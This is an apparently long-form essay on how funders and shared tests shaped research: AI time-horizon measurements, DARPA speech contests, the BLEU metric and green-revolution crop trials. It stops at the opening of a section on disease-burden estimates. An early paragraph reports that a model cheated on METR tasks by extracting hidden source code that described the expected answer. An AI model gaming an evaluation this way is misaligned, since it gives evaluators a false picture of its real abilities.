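METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and considered it nearly saturated by February. Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval was wide because METR can't tell where a model's ability ends until the model fails enough long tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks available. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

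In June, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It relied partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic to conclude that progress was roughly on trend. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

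*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

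The trend is more robust than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human times to the analysis, and the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could mean anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

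A more basic objection is that the tasks test skills that developers already train into their models for commercial reasons. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, most of them hacking puzzles and machine-learning problems. Scores on these tasks could rise quickly without a matching improvement in other jobs, even if no developer was trying to improve its position on the chart.

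METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The new set has longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so an error of a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress.

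The same pace may not hold for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from using a separate index of model ability to estimate METR horizons, but it is hard to attribute a difference this large to that alone.

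METR has started to test work that a computer can't score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Open Philanthropy had offered to pay for tests with human judges in 2023, but a computer could score both of the benchmarks that governments adopted from its funding call. Evaluators now have a stronger reason to pay for human judges, because the leading models have solved so many of the tasks that are easy to score.

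## How DARPA made shared tests the standard in speech and language research

In the 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was the main funder of American AI research, whereas Coefficient Giving was one of several funders when it asked for tests of agents. When DARPA decided how speech researchers should measure their progress, it could make grants depend on the results. The method it chose later spread through most of AI.

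### Why the money stopped

In April 1964, the US agencies that funded machine translation jointly set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess it (Hutchins 1996). John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, and two of its members had formerly worked on machine translation. Its 1966 report found that machine translation was not cost-effective compared with human translators and concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of anything useful (quoted in Hirst 2013).

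Pierce was harsher about speech recognition. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems, watched them fail for obscure reasons, and gained no "simple, clear, sure knowledge". According to Koch and Peterson, his criticism largely halted funding for computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one more attempt at speech recognition between 1972 and 1975.

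DARPA continued to fund other AI research and asked for little in return. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing programmes, believed in funding people rather than projects, and a $2.2 million grant to MIT in 1963 became the model for later grants. The leading grantees met to help the agency plan its next year or two. Some programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the results, and grantees avoided embarrassing one another in front of them, so these managers judged the work partly by how nervous a speaker looked.

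### What the new programme required

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest that would immediately show the agency what its funding had produced. Charles Wayne, who had just arrived from the National Security Agency, ran the first one in 1987. Koch and Peterson credit Sears with the idea, but Orr and Kang credit Wayne. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also gives a large role to Fred Jelinek of IBM, which supplied data.

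Researchers call the arrangement the common task method, or Common Task Framework. DARPA chose a task, such as transcribing speech, and every team received the same recordings and correct transcripts for building its system. NIST, as a neutral examiner, tested the systems on recordings the teams had not seen, and a computer could calculate the scores. The teams then had to explain their methods to one another, and the winner got the grant.

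Transcription is usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a traveller says "show me flights to Boston on Monday" and the system writes "show me flights to Austin Monday", one of the seven words is wrong and one is missing, so the error rate is 29%. The two mistakes count equally, although only the wrong city changes the meaning of the request.

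Such scores were crude, but they resolved an old argument between rule-based and statistical methods. The 1987 contest had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University's system used hand-written rules, while BBN Technologies' system used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which words are most likely. BBN's system won narrowly. Five more teams took part the following year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won easily. It might have taken much longer to gain support under the old system, in which DARPA favoured a few famous researchers and their students. DARPA's test therefore widened the range of methods that researchers took seriously, at least at first.

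In 1991 Wayne explained in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* that DARPA wanted technology the Department of Defense could use in many kinds of applications. DARPA could replace a particular test without giving up shared testing, and the tasks changed over the decade. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) describes a move from requests for air travel information to news broadcasts and then to Switchboard, a collection of spontaneous conversations full of half-finished words and corrections.

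### An old idea with a new sponsor

Liberman says in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* that DARPA invented this way of organising research, but most of its parts were already about 25 years old. Around 1960, two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and stored the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Highleyman later offered to mail a copy to anyone who paid for duplication and postage.

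According to Orr and Kang, when researchers tried rival methods on the same characters, one method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy scored 19.6%. One of those inventors, Bledsoe, then trained his system on the writing of 40 people and tested it on the other ten, probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data. Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that researchers working on document search had also shared tasks since the 1960s.

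Highleyman's characters became a common benchmark without a powerful sponsor, but benchmarking didn't become standard across AI. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck essay that defends benchmarks, says they "hibernated" in the 1970s and became popular only in the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes the change to DARPA, which had "the authority and the resources" to impose a new norm.

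That delay is good evidence that the funder mattered. Anyone could have copied Highleyman, but speech researchers adopted shared tests as a norm only after DARPA tied money to them. The delay may instead reflect immature technology. Hidden Markov models also dated from the 1960s, and they had done poorly partly because computers were slow and digital recordings scarce. A contest in 1970 might have produced seven bad systems and no clear winner, and no funder could then have made shared tests attractive.

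### How the method reached people DARPA didn't pay

DARPA first used grant renewals to get researchers to adopt shared tests. A programme manager could see from the scores whether a team had improved, and could show them to superiors who remembered Pierce's criticism. Church and Hestness believe that no other kind of speech and language programme could have won funding in America at the time. Researchers had few other sources of funding, so they accepted the tests, though one compared being tested to being back in first grade.

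Shared data made the tests useful to people without grants. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues explain in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022) that the Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 because a shortage of shareable data was holding the field back. In the same year, DARPA and NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of shared tasks on searching text. Some laboratories joined DARPA's evaluations without its funding. Researchers also began running the tests on their own systems, as often as every hour, with data they had set aside.

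Specialists elsewhere noticed DARPA's tests. *CLARE*, a 1994 report on a language-processing project, includes a digest of evaluation research that describes their "noticeable impact" on the subject. Two years later, the *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation* named TREC and the DARPA-backed Message Understanding Conferences as the most prominent examples of assessment for written language. It also criticized these contests for scoring whole systems on particular tasks, arguing that this encouraged short-cuts and made the underlying technologies hard to compare.

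Publication norms changed more slowly. Church and Hestness recall that few papers on computational linguistics had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later. In 1993 Church helped start a small workshop for researchers who worked with large collections of text, and it grew into one of the field's main conferences. He had wanted to make room for one more kind of work, but later wrote that "there is no longer much room for anything else".

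By then shared tests no longer depended on DARPA. In the early 1990s Bell Labs turned NIST's handwriting data into MNIST, a set of digits that became one of the most famous benchmarks in machine learning. Conferences held their own contests, and companies paid for some of them. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate, and about 40,000 teams formed to try. Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work.

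The contests continued after the government stopped being the dominant funder of AI research. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. "NIST no longer matters," Church told Koch and Peterson. Influence over the tests is still concentrated, but in different institutions. A researcher who had studied some 400 institutions told AIhub that about 12 of them had created the datasets that account for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning. DARPA therefore had a lasting influence on the practice of competing on shared data, but much less on which data researchers now use.

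### Did shared tests narrow AI research?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking narrowed AI research to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They base this partly on interviews with 45 people, including officials from DARPA and NIST who had introduced the contests. They also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for five approaches to machine learning. They used a statistical model to estimate how many papers on each approach appeared over time and when the rate changed sharply.

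Work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while the number of papers per year on the other approaches stayed roughly flat. Their share fell because the field as a whole was growing fast. If the total number of papers grows by 10% a year, an approach that produces the same number every year loses half its share in about seven years.

They argue that once conferences expect the best score yet on a benchmark, the safest career choice for a researcher is to make a small improvement to the top-scoring system. Larger networks trained on more data reliably scored higher, so companies that had the computers and the data had little reason to risk a different approach. A scientist at Apple described adding data and computation as the "path of least resistance". Approaches that were easier to explain, or that learned from fewer examples, got no credit for those strengths in a table of accuracy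 scores.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, the later version of the argument, adds that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks favoured deep learning because it was accurate, and deep learning then made benchmarks harder to replace because reviewers can't easily judge an opaque network by its reasoning or its fit with a theory.

Shared tests alone did not make one method dominant. For 25 years after DARPA's first contest in 1987, several families of methods competed on roughly equal terms. Support vector machines, which separate categories with the widest possible margin, were fashionable in the mid-1990s, and Bayesian models, which reason with probabilities, followed in the 2000s. Koch and Peterson accept this, and argue that peer review and mathematical theory kept researchers valuing things other than test scores, while limited data and slow computers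 prevented any one method from scoring far above the rest.

Critics of their account can explain most of the change without the tests. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled pictures, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. Its design closely resembled that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000, because its makers could train it on graphics chips built for video games. On this view, researchers moved to neural networks because chips and data had finally made them much better, and they would have noticed a gain that large with almost any way of judging results.

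In 2017, two prize-winning researchers compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, who built LeNet, later argued that giving up better-performing methods just because nobody could yet explain them was like looking for lost keys under a street light. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls deep learning a triumph for benchmarks, because the contests showed that an unfashionable method worked, much as they had with BBN's system.

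Publication counts can't decide between these explanations, because both predict a surge after 2012. A comparison with a field that had the same chips and data but no benchmarks would help, but Koch and Peterson have no such field. Their most useful evidence that the tests had an effect is a smaller change in how papers reported results. Early machine-learning papers often contained a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learned from few examples. Tables that gave accuracy alone largely replaced these graphs. Researchers thus dropped a measure they already knew how to use, without DARPA having to forbid it. Keeping it might not have led to better AI, since large networks might have won on that measure too once data became plentiful.

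### BLEU, a score that outlasted its critics

Machine translation was especially hard to score automatically because a sentence can have many good translations. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, which scores a computer's translation by counting the words and short phrases it shares with a human one.

BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of runs in the computer's output that also appear in the human reference. A repeated run earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a system can't score well by writing "the the the". The four precisions are then multiplied and the fourth root taken:

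BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if the output is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

Take the reference "the committee will vote on the new budget on Monday", which has ten words, and three possible outputs:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU (× 100) |
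|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee will vote on the budget on Monday | 9/9 | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 0.895 | 67 |
| the committee will vote on the old budget on Monday | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1 | 66 |
| on Monday the committee votes on the new budget | 8/9 | 5/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0.895 | 36 |

The second output gets the budget wrong but scores 66. The third is a good translation but scores 36 because its words are in a different order. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out some of these misleading scores. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), BLEU is still good at identifying poor translations and detecting large improvements. It is less reliable when the translations are already good.

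Machine translation researchers mostly ignored metrics that were better than BLEU. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8% reported BLEU. In 74.3% of the papers, BLEU was the only evaluation, with no other metric or human judges, and in 2019 and 2020 the figure was 82.1%. Over the decade, researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics and shown that they agreed better with human judgement. Of these, 89% never appeared in a translation paper at the main conferences, except in the papers that introduced them.

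The choice of metric could change which system won. In a 2020 contest on Japanese-to-English news translation, the NiuTrans system scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than one from Tohoku University and its partners, a gap that most papers would treat as a real improvement. The Tohoku system came narrowly first on chrF, which compares strings of characters, and in the human evaluation. Marie and colleagues also found that replacing one sentence of the Tohoku output with a single token repeated 10,000 times lowered the system's BLEU score from 25.5 to 18.7.

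Researchers valued BLEU because it let them compare a new system with older ones, which was one source of its increasing returns. But some of these comparisons were unreliable because scores depended on how the software split words and handled punctuation. Changing those steps raised the Tohoku system's score from 25.5 to 27.8 without altering the translation. Nearly 40% of papers in 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, often without showing that the calculations matched. Many researchers did not use SacreBLEU, a standard tool for calculating BLEU that had existed since 2018.

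Reviewers reinforced the habit of reporting BLEU. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a rival metric, METEOR, but not BLEU. Libovický (2021), in *Machine Translation Weekly 85*, suggests a more innocent origin for the weak evaluations. The papers that introduced neural translation showed such large gains that they didn't need careful tests, and later researchers may have copied their format even though their own gains were much smaller.

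BLEU fits the idea of a harmful lock-in better than the QWERTY keyboard does. Researchers knew of better scores, some of them free and easy to run, and could have reported chrF alongside BLEU. Most didn't, probably because a second score brought little reward and might have made their system look worse. The harm is harder to measure, since BLEU also ranked many systems correctly.

The main alternatives to BLEU are now learned metrics. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes the best known, COMET, a language model that predicts the score a human judge would give a computer's translation, using the original sentence, the translation and usually a human reference. It can score a good paraphrase highly even if it shares few words with the reference. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) found BLEU scores in 341 of 345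 recent translation papers and COMET scores in 36.

Translation has been slower to change than other language tasks. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), which covers 14,171 papers from the preceding six years, finds that more than 40% of the 2025 papers on generating dialogue used a language model as a judge, while translation researchers still relied heavily on word-overlap metrics. COMET may help to reform the evaluation contests, but it also depends on them, because its developers trained it on scores that human judges had given in earlier ones. Like BLEU scores, COMET scores can differ between versions and software settings, so researchers who switch to it still can't safely copy a rival's score from an old paper.

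## How the Rockefeller and Ford foundations shaped crop testing in the green revolution

DARPA gave every team the same recordings, so differences in score came from the systems. Plant breeders can't hold growing conditions constant in the same way. A wheat that yields well on one farm may fail on another with less rain or poorer soil, so breeders who rank varieties must decide where to grow them and how much water and fertiliser to give them. In the 1950s and 1960s, Rockefeller Foundation staff made many of these decisions for wheat research in Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia. Their testing methods spread along with their varieties, which helped to start the green revolution, in which India, Pakistan and other countries rapidly increased their harvests.

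### From Mexico to an international trial

The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began a joint programme in 1943 to improve maize, wheat and beans. Most breeders then believed they should develop a variety in the place where farmers would grow it. A 1954 report from Rockefeller's programme in Colombia called this "axiomatic". *The Wide Adaptation of Green Revolution Wheat* (Baranski, 2015) uses the foundation's archives to trace how Norman Borlaug, who joined the Mexican programme in 1944, overturned that view.

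Borlaug grew two generations of wheat a year to speed up breeding. He planted one in Sonora, an irrigated coastal region in the north-west, and the next near Mexico City, ten degrees of latitude further south, at a much higher altitude and with heavy rain. He discarded plants that did well in only one place. Probably by accident, this favoured wheat that grows normally regardless of day length. Unlike North American wheats, which need particular day lengths, Borlaug's could grow on several continents. By 1955 he had also crossed in a dwarfing trait from a Japanese variety. The shorter, thicker straw could carry heavy grain without falling over, so farmers could apply much more fertiliser. By then he was testing new varieties only on well-fertilised plots.

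In 1960 Borlaug sent seed to twenty sites in the Americas, and two years later he began a second series of trials with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). He merged the two in 1964. The first combined trial compared 25 varieties at 34 sites in 23 countries, on irrigated and rain-fed land, with and without fertiliser. Five Mexican varieties had the highest average yields. Borlaug called a variety's ability to yield well across many environments "wide adaptation", and made it a central aim of Rockefeller's wheat breeding.

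The US Department of Agriculture had already been testing wheat in several countries since 1950 for resistance to stem rust, a fungal disease, and Borlaug had taken part. The Rockefeller Foundation's money turned a similar arrangement into a permanent system for comparing yields. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines, which opened in 1962, and a maize and wheat centre in Mexico that became CIMMYT in 1966. Young scientists from the Middle East and South Asia trained in Mexico and took Borlaug's methods home.

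Rockefeller's leaders don't seem to have asked for wide adaptation. George Harrar, the foundation's president, said in an interview in the early 1960s that most agricultural advances chiefly benefit the region where they originate. But he had already decided that Borlaug should work on a much larger international scale. So the foundation shaped the method mainly by choosing Borlaug, who then helped choose others. Baranski finds that two of the strongest advocates of wide adaptation, Charles Krull and R. Glenn Anderson, began to argue for it only after working closely with Borlaug.

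### What an average yield leaves out

Suppose breeders test two varieties at three sites. The yields are in tonnes per hectare.

| Variety | Poor site | Middling site | Good site | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| B | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

A yields more on average, but a farmer on the poor site who switches from B to A loses 0.8 tonnes per hectare, more than a third of the harvest.

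The average also depends on the choice of sites. If 70% of a country's wheat land is like the poor site, 20% like the middling one and 10% like the good one, B would average 2.76 tonnes across the country and A only 2.44. But if the testers water and fertilise the poor site until it performs like the middling one, A's lead in the trial doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 tonnes, even though conditions on the farms haven't changed.

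Finlay and Wilkinson (1963), in *The analysis of adaptation in a plant-breeding programme*, offered a way to see such differences. They grew 277 barley varieties at three sites in South Australia for several seasons. They used the mean yield of all the varieties at a site each season to measure how good the conditions were. They then fitted a straight line for each variety, relating its yield to that mean.

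In the example, the site means are 1.8, 3.8 and 5.8. From the poor site to the good one, the mean rises by 4.0 tonnes, A's yield by 5.2 and B's by 2.8. The slopes are therefore 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B, and with m as the site mean the lines are

A = 4.0 + 1.3(m − 3.8)

B = 3.6 + 0.7(m − 3.8).

A variety with a slope above 1 gains more than most from good conditions, and one with a slope below 1 is steadier. The two lines cross at an m of about 3.1, so B is the better choice on land where the varieties average less than 3.1 tonnes. The slopes depend on which other varieties are in the trial, so they aren't fixed properties of the plants.

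Keith Finlay analysed some of Borlaug's own data and later joined CIMMYT. In 1964 he found that the newer Mexican wheats as a group had higher and more stable yields than competing varieties, which supported Borlaug. Two years later he warned Borlaug that Lerma Rojo 64, one of the first Mexican varieties that India imported in bulk, was less stable and better suited to high-yielding conditions. Krull, who ran the analysis of the international trials, had averaged yields with equal weight for every location, so his averages could not show how a variety's performance depended on growing conditions.

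Baranski applied Finlay and Wilkinson's method to Indian trials from 1964 to 1966, comparing Lerma Rojo, a Mexican variety, with C306, a tall Indian one. On irrigated land, Lerma Rojo averaged 2.96 tonnes per hectare and C306 averaged 2.89. On rain-fed land, C306 averaged 2.36 and Lerma Rojo 2.11. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that C306 was better on rain-fed land. More fertiliser would probably have helped Lerma Rojo. Still, the results don't support Borlaug's claim that Lerma Rojo's great strength was its performance "fertilized or unfertilized".

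Borlaug confused adaptation to different latitudes with adaptation to poor growing conditions. His wheat could grow at many latitudes because day length hardly affected it. He and Krull also claimed that it would outperform local varieties with little water or fertiliser, but that doesn't follow from its tolerance of different day lengths. A plant can do well on irrigated farms from Mexico to the Punjab and still do badly on a dry farm next to one of them.

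### Why the testers used so much fertiliser

Borlaug and Krull had respectable reasons for testing on good land. On poor soil most varieties yield about the same, so a slightly richer patch of ground can determine which one yields most. Borlaug thought two years of irrigated trials were more reliable than five years of rain-fed ones. He also expected fertiliser to become cheap, which would make varieties bred for existing farms out of date by the time farmers could buy them. He was right about the direction of change, since India's fertiliser use is now several times its 1960s level.

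Other breeders wanted to test crops under farmers' own conditions. When Krull visited Iraq in 1966, he found that C. L. Pan, a breeder working for the FAO, had left his plots unfertilised because local farmers used no fertiliser. Krull urged him to fertilise and irrigate. Pan wrote to his former professor that he was ready to try this, but a year later he still told Krull that Iraq needed drought-resistant wheat, because more than two thirds of its crop depended on rain. The foundation's preferred test conditions could thus spread to a scientist employed by another organisation.

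In India, Rockefeller had more direct influence. Anderson helped coordinate the national wheat programme from its creation in 1965. When the Mexican varieties did worse than expected in early trials, a committee moved them to separate trials with high levels of fertiliser. In 1967 the committee set the level at 135 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Indian cropland received an average of between 3.7 and 8.2 kilograms between 1965 and 1970, so the test plots received at least 16 times as much as an average field. Some trials didn't include a local variety, as J. S. Kanwar, a senior soil scientist, complained in 1969.

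Indian officials had their own reasons to follow Rockefeller's advice. The monsoon failed in 1965, India was at war with Pakistan, and the US government was holding back food aid to press for changes in farm policy. India's economic planners had wanted to spread scarce fertiliser evenly across the country. Baranski argues that wide adaptation helped scientists reply that if the new wheat did well everywhere, research on irrigated land would eventually help everyone. India bought 18,000 tons of Mexican seed in 1966 and guaranteed farmers a minimum price for wheat. Without the drought and the diplomatic pressure, Rockefeller's advice might have had much less effect.

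The two foundations sometimes had different priorities. Ford had backed a programme in India since 1961 that aimed to fit farming advice to each district. According to the Indian economist Samar Sen, the main obstacle to this was India's bureaucracy, which set general rules and left local officials little discretion. Such a centralised administration had good reason to prefer a variety it could recommend everywhere.

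### The same method in maize and rice

People remember the green revolution because its wheat spread and its institutions survived, so it is a poor guide to how often a funder's early choices last. Rockefeller's less celebrated maize programme is a better comparison, because it had the same funder as the wheat programme, was also in Mexico, and also tended to use irrigated, fertilised test plots. By the mid-1960s, new varieties made up over 95% of Mexico's wheat but only 13% of its maize.

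In the early 1960s, about 10% of Mexico's maize land was irrigated, compared with 89% of its wheat land. Wheat farmers in Sonora therefore worked under conditions much like those of the trials, whereas most maize farmers grew food for their own families on small, rain-fed plots. Over generations, these maize farmers had selected seed that would produce some crop even in a bad year. Those who planted hybrids had to buy new seed every season, while wheat farmers could save theirs. HistPhil's *The Green Revolution* (2016) quotes a Rockefeller employee who observed that hybrids generally had to suit a specific climate before they could outperform local maize.

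IRRI bred its first famous rice variety, IR8, with plenty of water and fertiliser. Farmers with irrigation across Asia adopted the new rice, but on low-lying land in India and Bangladesh, monsoon floods covered the short plants.

Rockefeller's support was therefore not enough to make farmers adopt a variety when the test plots looked nothing like their fields. Yet the foundation's maize breeders kept selecting for irrigated, heavily fertilised land until the late 1960s, long after they could see that most maize farmers weren't planting the resulting varieties.

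### What the new varieties achieved

*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that high-yielding varieties of all crops raised yields in the developing world by 44% between 1965 and 2010. Improved varieties of different crops became available at different times, so comparing countries whose land suited different crops helps to separate the effect of the seed from other changes. The paper also estimates that if the green revolution had come ten years later, the developing world's income per head in 2010 would have been 17% lower and its population 223 million higher. The cumulative loss of output would have been about $83 trillion, roughly a year of global production. An earlier version of the study found that the new varieties reduced both births and deaths, so the fall in births must have had the larger effect on population.

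The loss from having no green revolution at all is much harder to estimate. Blattman, in *The most important economic event of the past century*, quotes Gollin and colleagues' estimate that income per head in the developing world might be half its current level. They call the scenario of no green revolution "somewhat implausible", presumably because somebody would have bred better crops eventually.

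These benefits are very large, and any fair judgement of the foundations has to include them. But they don't settle whether the trials were well designed, because they come from comparing the varieties that farmers got with the same varieties arriving later. A critic of the trials would instead compare them with the varieties that breeders might have produced by also selecting on dry, unfertilised land. Nobody has a good estimate of that difference. It could be small, because the irrigated areas offered the quickest gains and a country short of grain needed those first.

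Studies by Francine Frankel and Wolf Ladejinsky in 1969 found that farmers with irrigation and capital had benefited most from the green revolution. India's wheat production rose greatly, but Baranski reports that the total supply of grain and pulses per person has not increased since the green revolution, and that the supply of protein-rich pulses has fallen. Keeping up with India's population growth was still an achievement. But a government can't use a trial that ranks wheat varieties by tonnes of grain to decide whether the country should be growing lentils.

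Critics also blame the new seed for the loss of local varieties. The Ford School's *Borlaug Wheat and the Green Revolution* describes modern varieties displacing traditional wheat and rice. Scientists had recorded around 110,000 traditional kinds of rice alone. This criticism is weaker for north-west India, where a few varieties of wheat already dominated before the 1960s. But two varieties that India released in 1967, which its scientists had selected from Borlaug's material, dominated wheat in the north for over a decade. The coordinator of the national programme called this "a dangerous situation" in 1975, because one new strain of disease could have ruined the crop. Ranking varieties by average yield encourages such dominance, because it leads to the same variety being chosen for every field in a region.

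### Did more donors change the trials?

In 1971 the World Bank, the two foundations and a group of governments formed the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR) to pay for CIMMYT, IRRI and two other centres. If the trials had stayed the same because the funding base was narrow, they should have changed once other donors joined.

The testing methods did change, but the first moves came from the original funders, before CGIAR was founded in 1971. In 1967 CIMMYT started Plan Puebla, a project for rain-fed maize farmers in central Mexico. Yields rose, but the farmers found that their own seed responded better to fertiliser than CIMMYT's did. In the same year Borlaug wrote that CIMMYT would need experts in dry-land farming if it wanted to expand into Turkey, Iran and North Africa. In 1969 Lowell Hardin of the Ford Foundation asked whether a truly superior wheat shouldn't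 also be superior under stress. By then, public criticism and the wish to work in drier countries were already creating pressure to change the method.

CIMMYT kept its basic approach after new donors arrived. In 1972 it set out to help as many farmers as possible, but it still bred on uniform, well-watered plots, which it described as a dependable first step. A year later it dropped Plan Puebla, which it considered too far from plant breeding. In Turkey, where its varieties did little better than local ones on the dry central plateau, its scientists turned to conserving soil moisture. By 1975 many rice scientists had concluded that one variety could not suit all of Asia. That year IRRI stopped releasing named varieties and concentrated on supporting national programmes.

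The clearest result of wider funding was a new centre, ICARDA, which sixteen donors opened in Syria in 1977 to work on crops for dry land. It employed economists and sociologists as well as breeders. During the planning, a Ford consultant worried that donors might not accept a centre that couldn't point to a product like IR8. New funding seems to have added a second approach more easily than it changed the existing one.

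CGIAR is an imperfect test of the effects of having more donors, because the donors' aims changed as their number grew. Under Robert McNamara, the World Bank was shifting its focus from economic growth to poverty, and a single large donor with the same priorities might also have paid for ICARDA. The new donors were not independent of the old ones either, since they joined largely because the system the foundations had built appeared to work.

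### Letting farmers choose

In participatory breeding, a more radical change of method, breeders grow candidate varieties in farmers' fields with the farmers' usual water and fertiliser, and the farmers help decide which ones go forward. In the worked example, a farmer on poor land would pick B, whatever the average was. Farmers can also judge qualities that a yield trial does not measure, such as taste or straw for animals.

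Participatory breeding gained ground in the 1980s, and breeders of barley, maize, potatoes and other crops began to use it in their programmes in the early 1990s. ICARDA's barley programme became a model, and a World Bank report on participatory breeding describes it alongside the disappointing uptake of modern varieties in regions that the green revolution had bypassed. CGIAR eventually set up a system-wide programme on participatory research. *Responding to the challenges of impact assessment of participatory research* (Lilja and Dixon, 2008) contrasts this emerging strategy with the older premise that technology can cross political and climatic boundaries. The method took hold in CGIAR some twenty years after the funding had broadened, so a wider group of donors may have made it possible but didn't bring it about quickly.

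Institutions can resist such reforms long after their first funders have left. McGuire (2008), in *Path-dependency in plant breeding*, uses the history of Ethiopia's sorghum programme to explain why participatory reforms struggle there. Baranski makes a similar argument about Indian wheat, pointing to the seed banks, laboratories, scientific training and centrally allocated budgets that grew up around the original approach. From 1979 to 1996, the World Bank supported a project to move Indian crop research closer to local conditions. Ten years after it began, projects with broad national coverage still got priority for funds.

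In 2013, four decades after Rockefeller's staff had left Delhi, Baranski interviewed wheat scientists in northern India. Of the 25 who gave answers detailed enough to classify, 15 worked on one of the programme's large climatic zones and only two on specific growing conditions. Roughly half of the scientists wanted more research tailored to local conditions. The sample was small and skewed towards senior staff, but it suggests that the testing system outlasted its first funder and continued even though many people working in it no longer agreed with it.

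Habit may not be the only reason India's wheat programme kept testing for wide adaptation. The rice programme grew out of the same foundations' work, but by the early 1980s it had accepted that breeding must be decentralised, while the wheat programme made no similar change. Growing conditions in India vary much more for rice than for wheat, so testing for wide adaptation harmed wheat farmers less and its failures were easier to overlook.

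## Two measurement programmes backed by the Gates Foundation: disease burden and teacher evaluation

The Gates Foundation backed two measurement programmes that had very different results, as Rockefeller's wheat and maize programmes did. Since 2007 the foundation has paid for estimates of how much healthy life the world loses to each disease, and researchers, aid agencies and some governments now rely on them. In 2009 it began paying American school districts to score their teachers. In 2017 Bill Gates announced that the foundation would stop investing directly in new schemes of that kind.

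### Counting lost years of healthy life

COVID-19 dropped out of the world's ten leading causes of death in 2023, as Anderson (2026) reported in *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death*. Back pain and depression don't appear on such lists because they seldom kill people directly, though they cause many years of poor health.

The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, puts death and illness on one scale. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life:

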